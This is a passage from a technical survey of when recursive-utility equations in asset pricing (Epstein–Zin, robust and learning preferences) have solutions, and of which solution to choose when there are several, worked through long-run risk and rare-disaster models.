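Borovička and Stachurski also compute how the wealth-consumption ratio changes as parameters approach the boundary beyond which no solution exists. This ratio is the price of a claim to the whole payoff stream divided by today's payoff, and it is finite exactly when the recursion has a solution. In a version of the Schorfheide–Song–Yaron model with 27 states and ψ = 1.68, its average rises from about 1,640 to 2,420, 4,610 and 46,600 as mean growth goes from 0.15 to 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 percent a month. At 0.30 percent and ψ = 2.26, no solution exists. So even well short of the boundary, a value can be so sensitive to average growth that an estimate of it means little.

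When there are too many states for a matrix, Borovička and Stachurski simulate payoff paths and average (C_n/C_0)^(1−γ) over them. They check the method on Bansal and Yaron's process, where the exact M is 1.00045. Simulations of 250 months average 1.00069. Using 5,000 paths instead of 1,000 doesn't reduce the error, because 250 months is too short for persistent risk to accumulate fully. At 750 months the estimate falls to about 1.00055. These errors are harmless at Λ = 0.998, but they would matter for a process close to the boundary.

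### Tests that look one period ahead

M can be hard to compute because it is a limit, and it is specific to the Epstein–Zin certainty equivalent. Montrucchio and Stanca give conditions that involve only the next period and cover a wider range of attitudes to uncertainty. Let h(x) be the certainty equivalent of next period's payoff relative to today's, given the current state x. If some technical requirements are also met, a solution exists when βh(x)^(1−1/ψ) stays below 1 by some fixed margin in every state. No solution exists if this quantity is at least 1 in every state.

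These conditions average over the shocks, so the shocks can be unbounded. However, the conditions may be inconclusive when some states are favourable and others are not, as with the regime-switching process. Under Johannes and colleagues' preferences, βh(x)^(1−1/ψ) is 1.0002 in the good regime and 0.9987 in the bad one, so neither condition applies, and only the long-run test establishes that a solution exists. Under the other preference setting, it is above 1 in both regimes, so looking one period ahead is enough to rule out a solution.

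Montrucchio and Stanca apply their conditions to Mehra and Prescott's economy, using Weil's calibration. Consumption either grows by 5.4 percent or shrinks by 1.6 percent in a period, and β is 0.95. For γ up to 10 and ψ of at least 0.1, excluding γ = 1 and ψ = 1, a unique solution comparable to consumption always exists. But the margin can be small. With γ = 10, a solution no longer exists if both growth factors rise by 5 percent and ψ is above about 9.7, or if both fall by 3 percent and ψ is below about 0.2. These elasticities are extreme, and at ψ = 1.5 both growth factors would have to rise by about 16 percent before the same condition ruled out a solution.

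Another example has an agent with elasticity ψ = 1.5 that can't observe which of two growth regimes it is in. In one version, the agent weighs the regimes by their probabilities but dislikes not knowing which applies. If the low-growth regime is also made less persistent than in the original calibration, raising both growth factors by about 8.3 percent is enough for non-existence. In the other version, the agent evaluates each plan as if the worse regime were certain, and the increase has to be about 15.5 percent. We should expect a larger increase here when ψ is above 1, because the more pessimistic agent attaches a lower certainty equivalent to growth.

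Pohl, Schmedders and Wilms (2024), in *Existence of the Wealth-Consumption Ratio in Asset Pricing Models with Recursive Preferences*, also prove existence and non-existence results for models with long-run risk, jumps in volatility, time-varying disasters and learning. Their existence conditions come from explicit bounds based on Jensen's and Minkowski's inequalities, according to Montrucchio and Stanca. Neither set of conditions implies the other for Epstein–Zin preferences, so a model that fails one set may still satisfy the other.

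### When the state itself is unbounded

The equivalence theorem requires a compact set of states, but Bansal and Yaron's slow component can take any real value. Borovička and Stachurski prove a weaker theorem for such cases. A solution still exists exactly when Λ is below 1, but the theorem doesn't establish uniqueness or convergence from every starting guess. It also requires K, now an operator on functions, to satisfy a technical condition that they concede is hard to check in complex models.

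Hansen and Scheinkman's approach applies directly to unbounded states. Besides Λ < 1, it requires certain negative powers of the function e to have finite means under the new probabilities, and it guarantees a unique solution only for θ ≥ 1. For Bansal and Yaron's process, e(x) is exp((1−γ)x/(1−ρ)). X remains normal under the new probabilities and only its mean shifts, so the required means are finite and a solution exists.

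Montrucchio and Stanca find that long-run risk models with ψ > 1 have no solution that stays between two fixed multiples of the payoff, even when the growth rate passes the test. When X is very high, next period's payoff will almost certainly be far above today's. With ψ above 1, today's value has to reflect this, so its ratio to today's payoff can't be bounded.

Simulations of the full Schorfheide–Song–Yaron model by Borovička and Stachurski give Λ of about 0.9994. Λ falls as they loosen the truncation of the shocks, which they take as strong evidence that it is below 1 in the original model. Λ is indeed below 1 there, but the simulations again miss the rare states that matter, so 0.9994 is a poor estimate of its value without truncation. In the untruncated model, the expectation of (C_1/C_0)^(1−γ) is infinite, for the same reason that Christensen's first example has no solution. With γ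 = 8.89, the certainty equivalent of growth is then zero, so M and Λ are also zero. The condition on K fails too, because K maps even a constant function to one with an infinite mean.

At elasticities other than 1, we can settle Christensen's example directly for γ above 1. The one-period certainty equivalent of growth is exp(ν_g − ½(γ−1)e^(2h)), where h is log volatility, and this is never more than exp(ν_g). If ψ is above 1 and βexp(ν_g(1−1/ψ)) is below 1, the ratio of value to payoff is bounded above and below, and iterating upwards from the lower bound leads to a solution. With β = 0.999, ψ = 1.97 and mean growth of 0.16 percent a month, βexp(ν_g(1−1/ψ)) is 0.9998, so the condition holds. If ψ is below 1, today's value can be at most a fixed multiple of the certainty equivalent of the payoff two periods ahead, which is zero, so no positive solution exists. An agent with ψ above 1 can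 tolerate these tails because today's payoff keeps its value above zero whatever happens later, which is no longer true at ψ = 1.

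## Requiring thin tails in payoff growth

At unit elasticity the exponent 1−1/ψ is zero, so Λ equals β and the growth-rate test holds however fast payoffs grow. Yet the model with log-normal volatility has no solution in this case, because very large growth shocks are too likely. Christensen therefore restricts the tails of payoff growth. If they are thin enough, a solution exists for every discount factor below 1, and under a slightly stronger condition it is the only solution with thin tails.

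### The condition and the class of functions

The recursion is the log form from before,

v(x) = β log E[exp(v(X_{t+1}) + αu_{t+1}) | X_t = x],

where α = 1−γ and u_{t+1} = U_{t+1} − U_t is growth in per-period utility. With U_t = log C_t, this is log payoff growth. The state X_t is a stationary Markov process, meaning that the future depends on the past only through the current state and that X_t has the same distribution at every date.

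The thin-tail condition is that, for some p ≥ 1,

E[exp(|u|^p/c)] is finite for every c > 0.

The expectation is over the long-run distribution of growth, so one doesn't have to check each state separately. With p = 1, the condition requires growth to have exponential moments of every order, meaning that E[exp(k|u|)] is finite for every k. A larger p requires thinner tails. If the probability of a shock larger than x falls like exp(−cx^a), the condition holds for every p below a. It fails at p = a, because k can exceed c.

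Candidates for v must meet the same requirement. A function f of the state is in the class with exponent p if E[exp(|f(X)/c|^p)] is finite for every c > 0. Mathematicians call this class the heart of an exponential Orlicz space. The full space also includes functions whose expectation is finite for only some values of c. For example, if X is standard normal, E[exp((X/c)²)] equals 1/√(1−2/c²) when c exceeds √2 and is infinite otherwise. So f(X) = X is in the Orlicz space with exponent 2 but not in its heart, although it is in the heart for every p below 2. The norm of a function is the smallest c that makes the expectation at most 2. For f(X) = X with p = 2, the norm is about 1.63.

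The class includes every bounded function and many unbounded ones. It suits this recursion because T takes an exponential, averages it and then takes a log, and Tv has thin tails whenever v and u do. The class of bounded functions is too narrow when growth is unbounded, because applying T once to a bounded function can give an unbounded one. Requiring only a finite mean is too weak, because the expectation of the exponential may still be infinite.

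### What the theorem guarantees

Christensen's Theorem 4.1 states that if the condition holds for some p ≥ 1, T has a fixed point in the class with exponent p. If p > 1, two more conclusions follow:

- The fixed point is the only one in the class with exponent s, for every s above 1 and up to p.
- In the larger class with exponent 1, it is the smallest fixed point and the only stable one.

A fixed point of T is stable if repeatedly applying the linear approximation to T at that point eventually shrinks any deviation from it. When an agent's γ is above 1, the smallest v corresponds to the highest value.

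The theorem places no restriction on γ and requires only that β be below 1, so to apply it one needs to know only how the tails of growth behave. This generality also makes the condition on the tails stricter than any particular agent needs.

### Why a solution exists

The existence proof starts from a function v̄ that T lowers, so that Tv̄ ≤ v̄. Christensen uses

v̄(x) = (1−β) Σ β^(n+1) log E[exp(αu_{n+1}/(1−β)) | X_0 = x],

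where the sum runs over n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. It is a weighted sum of the logs of exponential moments, with one term for each future period. Hölder's inequality gives Tv̄ ≤ v̄. It bounds the expectation of exp(v̄ + αu) by E[exp(v̄/β)]^β times E[exp(αu/(1−β))]^(1−β), which separates the next period's growth from everything after it.

The drawback of this separation is the factor 1/(1−β), which magnifies the agent's risk aversion. In a monthly model with β = 0.998 and γ = 10, v̄ involves an exponential moment of order 4,500. The order grows without limit as β approaches 1, so a condition that works for every β must cover every exponential moment.

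T is monotone, so applying it again and again to v̄ gives a decreasing sequence. The sequence can't fall forever, because the additive recursion that gave a lower bound in the log-normal volatility model gives one here too. Its solution is

αΣβ^i E[u_i | X_0 = x], summed over i = 1, 2 and so on.

This sum is thin-tailed and is a lower bound on the limit of the iterates. For γ above 1, it corresponds to the stream's value to an agent with γ = 1. A decreasing sequence with a lower bound in the class has a limit in the class. Because T is continuous, this limit is a fixed point of T.

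The proof also suggests computing the value by iteration. If p > 1, the iteration converges to the solution from any starting guess that is in the class with exponent p and nowhere above v̄.

### Why discounting outweighs the distortion

Uniqueness depends on the fact that T is convex and therefore lies above its tangent at any fixed point v. The tangent, or subgradient, is the operator

Df(x) = βE[m f(X_{t+1}) | X_t = x], with m = exp(v(X_{t+1}) + αu_{t+1}) / E[exp(v(X_{t+1}) + αu_{t+1}) | X_t].

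The weights m define distorted probabilities, as the ratio does in the eigenvalue approach, so D is a discounted expectation under those probabilities. When γ is above 1, they put more weight on low growth and on states with a low continuation value.

Suppose v′ is another fixed point. Convexity gives

v′ − v = Tv′ − Tv ≥ D(v′ − v).

Applying D repeatedly to both sides gives v′ − v ≥ D^n(v′ − v) for every n. If the right-hand side goes to zero, v′ is at least v. The same argument at v′ shows that v is at least v′, so they are equal.

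Without the distortion, D^n would shrink at the rate β. With it, D^n f is β^n times the average of f n periods ahead, weighted by a product of n successive values of m. If this product shifts weight towards extreme states fast enough, D^n doesn't shrink, despite the discounting. In the disaster model with c = 1, b = 0.04 and βφ = 0.5, one more unit of disaster intensity today raises the discounted, distorted expectation of tomorrow's intensity by 0.60 at the smaller solution and by 1.66 at the larger one. At the larger solution, applying D repeatedly therefore magnifies the difference instead of shrinking it.

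Christensen's Lemma 3.1 rules this out when log m has thin tails with some p above 1. The log of the nth moment of m then grows no faster than a multiple of n^(p/(p−1)), which is n² for normal distributions. Discounting multiplies the bound on this log by β^n, since by Jensen's inequality E[exp(β^n|f|)] is at most (E[exp|f|])^(β^n). The product of β^n and n^(p/(p−1)) goes to zero for any β below 1, because exponential decay outpaces every power of n. In the class with exponent s > 1, D^n eventually shrinks each period to at most about β^((s−1)/s) of its previous size, which is 0.983 for β = 0.95 and s = 1.5.

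The product β^n n² can take a long time to become small. With β = 0.99, it first rises to about 5,400 near n = 200 and does not fall below 0.01 until about n = 2,000. As p approaches 1, the power p/(p−1) grows without limit, and at p = 1 the argument no longer works. The theorem therefore guarantees existence at p = 1 but uniqueness only for p > 1.

### Which distributions pass

| Log payoff growth | Condition holds for | Solutions at unit elasticity |
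| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal, or a mixture of finitely many normals | p < 2 | one thin-tailed solution |
| Normal, with variance equal to the absolute value of a normal variable | p < 4/3 | one thin-tailed solution |
| Disasters at a constant Poisson rate | p = 1 | one |
| Laplace, independent across periods | no p | one, if γ is not too high |
| Disasters with gamma-distributed intensity | no p | two, for Bidder and Smith's parameters |
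| Normal, with log-normal volatility | no p | none with a finite mean |

The normal case includes most long-run risk models with constant volatility. For Bansal and Yaron's process with ψ = 1 and γ = 10, Montrucchio and Stanca calculate

V_t = C_t exp(0.112 + 43.5X_t),

where X_t is the slow-moving component of growth. A rise of one standard deviation in X_t raises the value by about 7.6 percent. They also find a second solution, quadratic in X_t, whose tails are too heavy for Christensen's class.

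The limit of 4/3 comes from a model in which volatility varies. Bansal and Yaron model the variance of growth as a normal autoregression, so the variance can be negative. Christensen takes its absolute value and, for simplicity, drops the slow component. A growth shock of size x can then come from an extreme draw, an unusually high variance, or a combination of the two. The most likely combination has a variance proportional to x^(2/3), and its probability falls like exp(−kx^(4/3)). Random volatility therefore thickens the tails, but not enough to violate the condition.

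If the variance has an exponential tail, the same calculation gives exp(−kx), and the condition fails for every p. This affects models in which variance has a gamma distribution in the long run, including the square-root processes common in finance. Log-normal volatility is worse because growth then has no finite exponential moments except at order zero.

Disasters at a constant rate are a borderline case. The number of disasters has a Poisson distribution, whose tail falls slightly faster than any exponential but slower than exp(−x^p/c) for any p above 1. The theorem then shows that a solution exists, but not that it is unique. If growth is also independent across periods, a direct calculation shows that the solution is unique among functions of the state.

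When the disaster rate varies with a gamma distribution, Christensen fixes the problem by changing how damage grows with the number of disasters. In the original model, the expected damage from j disasters in one period is proportional to j. If it is proportional to j^ς instead, with ς at least ½ and below 1, and the variance of the damage doesn't depend on j, the condition holds for every p below 1/ς. The model then has a single thin-tailed solution instead of two solutions. Christensen remarks that the data would hardly distinguish the two versions. Under Bidder and Smith's parameters, two or more disasters occur in the same month only about once in 27,000 years, and with ς = 0.9, the expected damage from two disasters is 1.87 times the damage from one, rather than twice as much.

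### A unique value with tails that are too heavy

The condition is sufficient, but it isn't necessary. Suppose growth g is independent across periods. The current state then tells the agent nothing about the future, so any solution that depends only on the state must be a constant. Substituting a constant v into the recursion gives

v = βv + β log E[exp((1−γ)g)],

and therefore

v = β/(1−β) · log E[exp((1−γ)g)].

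This is finite whenever a single exponential moment is finite, the one of order 1−γ. There is then exactly one solution of this kind.

Let g have a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric and has exponential tails, with mean m and scale s. Then

E[exp((1−γ)g)] = exp((1−γ)m)/(1 − (1−γ)²s²)

as long as |1−γ|s is below 1. With β = 0.95, γ = 10, mean growth of 2 percent and a standard deviation of 2 percent, the value is 1.41 times the payoff. Normal growth with the same mean and standard deviation gives 1.41 as well. The Laplace agent has a finite value for any γ up to about 71, yet the thin-tail condition fails for every p, because E[exp(|g|/c)] is infinite once c is at or below s.

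The existence proof fails here because its upper function v̄ uses a moment of order 9/0.05 = 180, but this distribution has finite moments only up to an order of about 71. The failure has nothing to do with the agent's actual value.

The condition also restricts both tails of growth, but when growth is independent and γ is above 1, only the lower tail can cause problems. If g is never negative, exp((1−γ)g) is at most 1, so the value is finite however heavy the upper tail is.

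Montrucchio and Stanca give a different test for unit elasticity, which covers the Laplace example. Under mild technical conditions, exactly one solution stays between two fixed positive multiples of the payoff if the one-period certainty equivalent of growth also stays between two positive bounds. Otherwise, no such solution exists. For independent growth the certainty equivalent is a constant, so growth can have heavy tails and still pass the test if that constant is positive and finite. Bansal and Yaron's process fails the test because its expected growth can take any value, but it satisfies Christensen's condition, so neither test covers every case that the other does.

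### Robust preferences and additive rewards

Christensen's theorem also applies to an agent that receives per-period utility U_t directly and evaluates it by

V_t = U_t − βτ log E_t exp(−V_{t+1}/τ), with τ > 0.

Hansen and Sargent introduced this recursion in 1995 for risk-sensitive preferences, and later work derived it for robust preferences. The two are connected because −τ log E[exp(−V/τ)] (Christensen writes θ for τ) equals the smallest value of E[mV] + τE[m log m] over all probability weights m. The agent considers alternative models that lower its expected value, and the term in τ penalises those that depart far from the original. A lower τ reduces this penalty, so the agent is more cautious. The minimising weights are the distorted probabilities in the uniqueness proof, and they represent the robust agent's worst-case model.

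Substituting v_t = −(V_t − U_t/(1−β))/τ puts this recursion in the log form, with α = −1/(τ(1−β)). If U_t = log C_t, the recursion is the unit-elasticity Epstein–Zin recursion with γ above 1. If U_t is the reward itself, the thin-tail condition applies to changes in the reward rather than to its percentage growth.

Rewards whose increments are stationary fit this framework, even if the rewards themselves grow without bound. Suppose the reward changes by μ + σε each period, where ε is standard normal. Then

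V_t = U_t/(1−β) + βμ/(1−β)² − βσ²/(2τ(1−β)³).

This is finite for every β below 1, but it can be very sensitive to β. With μ = 0.1, σ = 1, τ = 1,000 and a current reward of zero, the value is 495 at β = 0.99, zero at β = 0.995 and about −400,000 at β = 0.999. The risk penalty grows with the cube of the horizon 1/(1−β), while the gain from drift grows only with its square.

The theorem does not cover rewards that compound. If the reward is multiplied by a random factor each period, its change is proportional to its current level, and neither the reward nor its change has a stationary distribution. A finite value may or may not exist in this case. A riskless reward that grows by 5 percent a period has no finite discounted sum at β = 0.96, because 1.05 × 0.96 is above 1. If the reward is a loss whose log changes by a normally distributed amount, even a two-period plan has a value of minus infinity,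 because exp(−U_1/τ) has an infinite expectation. Taking U_t = log C_t avoids both problems because it turns compounding into addition. The guarantee for every β below 1 therefore depends on how payoffs enter the recursion as well as on how they grow.

Stationarity is restrictive even when rewards are additive. Christensen's theorem requires the state to have a unique stationary distribution and to start from it, which rules out a payoff whose expected growth rate X_t follows a random walk. The recursion at ψ = 1 still has a solution in that case, of the form v = a + αβX_t/(1−β), but the theorem doesn't establish that it is unique.

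### Learning about a hidden state

In many models the agent can't observe the state that drives growth and has to infer it. Christensen's Theorem 5.1 covers the recursion

V_t = U_t − βτ log E[(E[exp(−V_{t+1}/τ₂) | ξ_t])^(τ₂/τ)],

where ξ_t is the hidden state. The inner expectation takes ξ_t as given, and the outer one averages over the agent's beliefs about it. The parameter τ₂ reflects distrust of the model of how growth evolves, and τ reflects distrust of the beliefs about ξ_t. When the two are equal and U_t = log C_t, this is the Epstein–Zin recursion with learning. When τ₂ is infinite, the agent trusts its model but not its beliefs, a special case of a theory of ambiguity aversion by Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji. They had proved existence and uniqueness for it with bounded utilities.

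The condition and conclusions are the same as in Theorem 4.1. The condition applies to growth in observed per-period utility, so one doesn't need to work out how the agent's beliefs are distributed. In Ju and Miao's model, a hidden regime determines average growth, so observed growth is a mixture of normals and the condition holds for p < 2. It also holds for p < 2 if the hidden state is a slow-moving normal process that the agent tracks with a Kalman filter, the standard method for estimating such a state.

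The theorem assumes that a finite list of numbers can summarise the agent's beliefs and that the agent updates them by a fixed rule, which need not be Bayes' rule. Learning must also have reached a steady state. A Kalman filter that starts with more uncertainty than its steady-state level takes time to settle, and during that time the recursion depends on the date. One can solve the steady-state recursion first and then work backwards from it. An unknown parameter that never changes is harder to handle, because the agent's uncertainty about it keeps shrinking.

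### Where truncated solutions converge

The thin-tail condition also helps to explain when truncation is safe. Christensen restricts the state to a compact set K and rescales the probabilities of moving within K so that they add up to 1. If the one-period growth terms are bounded on K, the truncated recursion has exactly one bounded solution v_K. Proposition 4.1 then shows that for any solution v of the original recursion,

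v_K(x) ≤ v(x) + ε_K for every x in K,

where ε_K = −β/(1−β) · log q_K and q_K is the lowest probability, over all starting points in K, of remaining in K for one more period. If q_K approaches 1 as K grows, ε_K goes to zero. The truncated solutions therefore can't converge to the larger of two solutions.

This inequality bounds v_K only from above. Thin tails with p > 1 prevent the truncated solutions from settling below v. If they did settle below v, applying T repeatedly to their lower limit would lead to a thin-tailed fixed point below v, but no such fixed point exists. So the truncated solutions converge to v at every state.

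The error bound is too loose to be very useful in practice when the state is persistent. If we truncate Bansal and Yaron's slow component at three standard deviations on either side, with ψ = 1, β = 0.998 and γ = 10, a state starting at the edge of this range has only about a 62 percent probability of staying inside for another month. The bound multiplies the log of that probability by β/(1−β), which is 499. The range would have to extend to about 35 standard deviations for the bound to guarantee that truncation lowers the value by no more than 1 percent. The actual error may be far smaller, but Proposition 4.1 doesn't show that.

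### Other elasticities

Thin tails give a weaker result when ψ differs from 1. For θ < 0, Christensen's Theorem 6.1 guarantees that a thin-tailed solution exists, but not that it is unique. The theorem assumes that the eigenvalue condition Λ < 1 holds, that the state is stationary under the new probabilities defined by the eigenfunction e, and that log e has thin tails under those probabilities for some p ≥ 1.

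The existence proof again uses a lower and an upper function. The lower one counts only today's payoff, and the upper one is a series that converges because Λ is below 1. The uniqueness proof no longer works, because the operator now combines a concave step, the certainty equivalent, with a convex one, so it doesn't necessarily lie above its tangent. Iterating the operator upwards from the lower function and downwards from the upper one still produces two sequences that converge to solutions. Any other solution between the two functions lies between these limits, so if the limits coincide, there is only one solution in that range.

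For normal autoregressions, log e is linear in the state, so its tails are thin and only the eigenvalue condition needs to be checked. Montrucchio and Stanca's uniqueness result for ψ ≠ 1 doesn't settle whether Bansal and Yaron's model can have more than one solution in that case, which they still regard as an open question as of October 2026.

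## Which value counts when the recursion has several solutions

When a recursion has two solutions, it gives one payoff stream two values, and economists disagree about what this means. *On Aggregators and Dynamic Programming* distinguishes two approaches to recursive utility. Koopmans started from axioms about how an agent ranks streams and derived the one-step equation from them. Any extra solution is then an artefact, because only one solution represents the original ranking. The other approach takes the one-step equation as given and looks for a utility that solves it. The equation then gives no reason to prefer one solution over another, and Bloise and colleagues conclude that it doesn't fully determine what the agent wants.

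Montrucchio and Stanca take the second approach but admit only solutions in a class of value processes that they define on economic grounds. They show when this class contains exactly one solution.

### Values comparable to the payoff

A value process is comparable to the payoff if the ratio V_t/C_t stays between two positive constants at every date and in every state. Value and payoff then grow at similar rates in the long run. Restricting value processes to this class excluded the extra solutions for a constant payoff.

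For ψ below 1, Montrucchio and Stanca's one-period condition for existence also guarantees that only one solution is comparable. For ψ above 1, they also require that h, the certainty equivalent of next period's payoff relative to today's, stays above some positive constant. Both results assume that the certainty equivalent is concave, meaning that if one uncertain prospect is always at least as good as another, a mixture of the two is worth at least the same mixture of their certainty equivalents. Epstein–Zin preferences satisfy this for every nonnegative γ, and so do common models of ambiguity aversion. Concavity matters because a concave curve that starts above the 45-degree line can cross it only once, and the proof extends this idea from curves to operators.

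At unit elasticity, concavity isn't needed to show that two solutions are equal if they stay within a fixed factor of each other. Multiplying tomorrow's value by q > 1 multiplies today's by at most q^β. So if two solutions never differ by more than a factor of q, they never differ by more than q^β. Applying the same bound again gives q^(β²), and the factor approaches 1 as the steps repeat, so the solutions must be equal. With β = 0.95, fifty rounds reduce a factor of 10 to 1.19.

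At other elasticities, one can adapt Marinacci and Montrucchio's ratio argument. Take ψ above 1 and two comparable solutions V and V′, and suppose again that the largest k for which V′ ≥ kV everywhere is below 1. With e = 1−1/ψ, the recursion gives

(V′_t/V_t)^e ≥ k^e + (1−k^e)(1−β)(C_t/V_t)^e.

Since V is at most a fixed multiple of C, the last term has a positive lower bound, which contradicts the choice of k. The same steps work for ψ below 1, using the lower bound on V/C instead.

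This argument requires only that the certainty equivalent rises with the outcomes and that halving all outcomes at most halves it. The uniqueness of the comparable solution therefore doesn't depend on risk aversion. The argument also shows that the lower bound on h is unnecessary when ψ is above 1. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2026), in *On the Bellman equation in recursive stochastic dynamic programming*, use the same property, which they call strong subhomogeneity, to prove uniqueness in planning problems. Their per-period payoffs lie between two positive constants, so every relevant value is comparable.

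Comparability can hold even when growth is unbounded. In Ju and Miao's hidden-regime model, for example, the agent's belief that the next period will be in the high-growth regime stays between 0.484 and 0.978. With ψ = 1.5 and β = 0.975, h never exceeds 1.019, which is below the limit of 1.079 for existence. Pohl and colleagues proved that a value exists at elasticities other than 1, and Montrucchio and Stanca prove that only one value is comparable to the payoff. Applying the recursion repeatedly converges to that value from any comparable starting guess.

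### A continuum of values at unit elasticity

Without the restriction to comparable values, uniqueness always fails at unit elasticity, because multiplying any solution V_t by λ^(β^(−t)), with λ between 0 and 1, gives another solution. Tomorrow's value V_{t+1} is then multiplied by λ^(β^(−t−1)). This factor is a known number, so it passes through the certainty equivalent. The recursion then raises it to the power β, which gives λ^(β^(−t)), the factor on V_t.

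Suppose the payoff is 1 every period, β is 0.95 and λ is 0.99. The value starts at 0.99 and falls to 0.88 after 50 periods, 0.18 after 100 and less than a billionth after 150. Today's value is slightly too low only because later values will be much lower, even though the payoff never changes. A λ above 1 also satisfies the equation, but the value then grows too fast for its discounted sum to be finite under any discount factor. Montrucchio and Stanca require such a sum to be finite, so they exclude these solutions at the outset. The solutions with λ below 1 meet this requirement because they lie below V_t.

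No two members of this family are comparable, because their ratio goes to zero. Each is therefore the only solution in its own class of mutually comparable processes. Montrucchio and Stanca extend their unit-elasticity theorem to such classes, with any suitable process Z replacing the payoff as the benchmark. The extension is useful for finding solutions but not for choosing between them, because every solution is unique when it is its own benchmark. Comparability can be used to select a value only if there is an independent reason for the benchmark, and the payoff is the obvious candidate.

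These extra solutions all depend on the calendar date, so none is separable, meaning equal to the payoff times a function of the current state. But the disaster model and the long-run risk model each have two separable solutions at unit elasticity.

### A second value in the long-run risk model

In Bansal and Yaron's model with constant volatility, ρ is the persistence of the slow-moving component X_t and σ is the standard deviation of its shocks. Montrucchio and Stanca set ψ to 1 and try values for which log(V_t/C_t) is a quadratic function of X_t. In terms of v_t = (1−γ)log(V_t/C_t), the recursion turns a coefficient q on X² into

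βρ²q/(1 − 2qσ²).

This leaves q unchanged in two cases, q = 0 and q = (1−βρ²)/(2σ²). With β = 0.998, ρ = 0.979, σ = 0.0003432 and γ = 10, the two values are

V_t = C_t exp(0.1121 + 43.47X_t)

and

V_t = C_t exp(−1.219 − 46.53X_t − 20,510X_t²).

The first solution is the log-linear one given earlier. The second is lower in every state, by a factor of at least 3.4. When X_t is zero, the first is 1.12 times the payoff and the second is 0.30 times. Neither solution is comparable to the payoff.

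Christensen's theorem allows only one thin-tailed solution here. To check that the second solution lies outside the thin-tailed class, multiply its exponent by 1−γ = −9, which gives

v_t ≈ 11.0 + 419X_t + 1.85×10⁵X_t².

In the long run X_t is normal with standard deviation 0.00168, so E[exp(qX²)] is finite only for q below (1−ρ²)/(2σ²), which is about 1.76×10⁵. The coefficient on X² in v is (1−βρ²)/(2σ²), which exceeds that limit whenever β is below 1. So exp(v) has an infinite mean for any calibration with β below 1, and the theorem still holds.

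The second solution still satisfies the recursion, because the recursion involves only the value one month ahead, and the mean of exp(v_{t+1}) given X_t is finite. But given today's state, the mean of exp(v) is infinite for any date 74 or more months from now. Montrucchio and Stanca start the process from a known X_0 and require only that values have a finite discounted sum, so their setting does not exclude this solution.

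The second solution can't be the value of an agent that prefers more payoff to less, under either of the two approaches to recursive utility. If two agents face the same shocks but one starts with a higher X_0, that agent receives more in every later period, so its value should be higher. The log-linear solution does rise with X_t. The second solution peaks when X_t is about two thirds of a standard deviation below zero, so from most states an improvement in growth prospects lowers it. For example, it falls from 0.30 to 0.26 times the payoff when X_t goes from zero to one standard deviation above zero.

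The distorted probabilities from the uniqueness proof show how the second solution sustains itself. At the log-linear solution, X_t has the same persistence under these probabilities as under the true ones, and only its mean shifts. At the second solution, the persistence parameter rises from 0.979 to 1/(βρ), or 1.023, so any sizeable deviation doubles in about 30 months. The agent evaluates the future as if growth prospects will become ever more extreme, in one direction or the other. It assigns a low value to extreme states because it expects them to lead to still more extreme states, which it values even less. Montrucchio and Stanca compare this feedback to monetary models in which a central bank responds too weakly to inflation, so that several inflation paths can be self-fulfilling.

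### Rare disasters at two elasticities

The second solution of the rare-disaster model is harder to dismiss. With H_t for the disaster intensity and Bidder and Smith's parameters, which include γ = 3.78 and β = 0.9992, Montrucchio and Stanca calculate the two unit-elasticity values as

V_t = C_t exp(0.369 − 83.4H_t) and V_t = C_t exp(−3.02 − 278.1H_t).

They coincide with Christensen's two solutions. At the average intensity, about 0.2 percent a month, the first value is 1.23 times the payoff and the second is 0.028 times. By the second value, the stream is only as good as a constant payoff of less than 3 percent of today's, which seems far too low for an economy that suffers a disaster about once every 42 years. But the second value still ranks states in the right order because, like the first, it falls as disasters become more likely.

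Requiring thin tails doesn't select one of the two solutions either, because neither has them. In the long run, E[exp(mH)] is finite only for m below about 901. The slopes of v in H_t are 232 and 773, and four times either slope exceeds 901, so E[exp(4v)] is infinite for both solutions. Unlike in Bansal and Yaron's model, the heavy tails come from growth itself, and no solution can avoid them.

The ambiguity disappears when Montrucchio and Stanca raise ψ to 1.9 and leave everything else unchanged. A solution exists because h is at most 1.00146, below the limit of 1.00169. Their uniqueness theorem for all comparable values doesn't apply, because h goes to zero as H_t rises, so they prove uniqueness only among separable values and leave open whether other comparable solutions exist. The ratio argument above rules those out, since it doesn't use the lower bound on h when ψ is above 1, so the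 separable value is the only comparable solution.

The two cases differ because today's payoff puts a positive lower bound on the value when ψ is above 1, but not when ψ = 1. The bound is (1−β)^(1/(1−1/ψ)) times today's payoff. With these parameters that is only about three ten-millionths of the payoff, but the proof works with any positive bound. Both unit-elasticity solutions keep falling relative to the payoff as H_t rises, and a value that did so when ψ is above 1 would violate the bound.

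### Stability and finite horizons

Comparability and separability restrict the form of a value. Another approach is to approximate the infinite stream by something finite, or start from a slightly wrong guess, and see what happens.

Christensen's stability criterion requires that deviations from a solution eventually shrink. This makes economic sense because a deviation is an error about value in the distant future, and the further away such an error is, the less it should matter to an agent that discounts. Stability also guarantees that discounted expectations under the distorted probabilities are finite.

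In the disaster model at ψ = 1, each further month multiplies a small error in the slope of v by 0.9958 near the first solution and by 1.0042 near the second. The first is therefore barely stable, and halving an error there takes about 14 more years of horizon. In Bansal and Yaron's model, an error in the coefficient on X² shrinks by about 4 percent a month near zero and grows by about 4.5 percent a month near the second solution. If a computer iterated the recursion, rounding errors would push it away from the unstable second solution in either model.

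A finite horizon leads to the same choice. Suppose the plan ends after n periods and its terminal value equals the last payoff, so that v starts at zero. In both models, the value converges to the stable solution as n grows. The unstable solutions are also limits of finite plans, but only of plans with very particular terminal values. For the continuum at unit elasticity, the terminal value has to be multiplied by λ^(β^(−n)), which shrinks just fast enough to cancel the discounting. Multiplying the terminal value by a fixed fraction κ multiplies today's value by only κ^(β^n), which goes to 1 as n grows.

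Truncating the state also favours the stable solution, because truncated solutions can't converge to the larger v, which is unstable in both models.

The table shows which of the known solutions each rule admits.

| Rule | Bansal–Yaron, ψ = 1 | Disasters, ψ = 1 | Disasters, ψ = 1.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparable to the payoff | neither | neither | the separable value |
| Separable | both | both | the separable value |
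| Thin-tailed v | log-linear | neither | the separable value |
| Stable | log-linear | the higher value | the separable value |
| Limit of finite horizons | log-linear | the higher value | the separable value |

The rules never select different values in these models, but some of them admit either no value or two values. Comparability is the most demanding rule and gives the strongest uniqueness result. When it admits no solution, the stability and finite-horizon rules still identify one.

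### The smallest or the greatest solution

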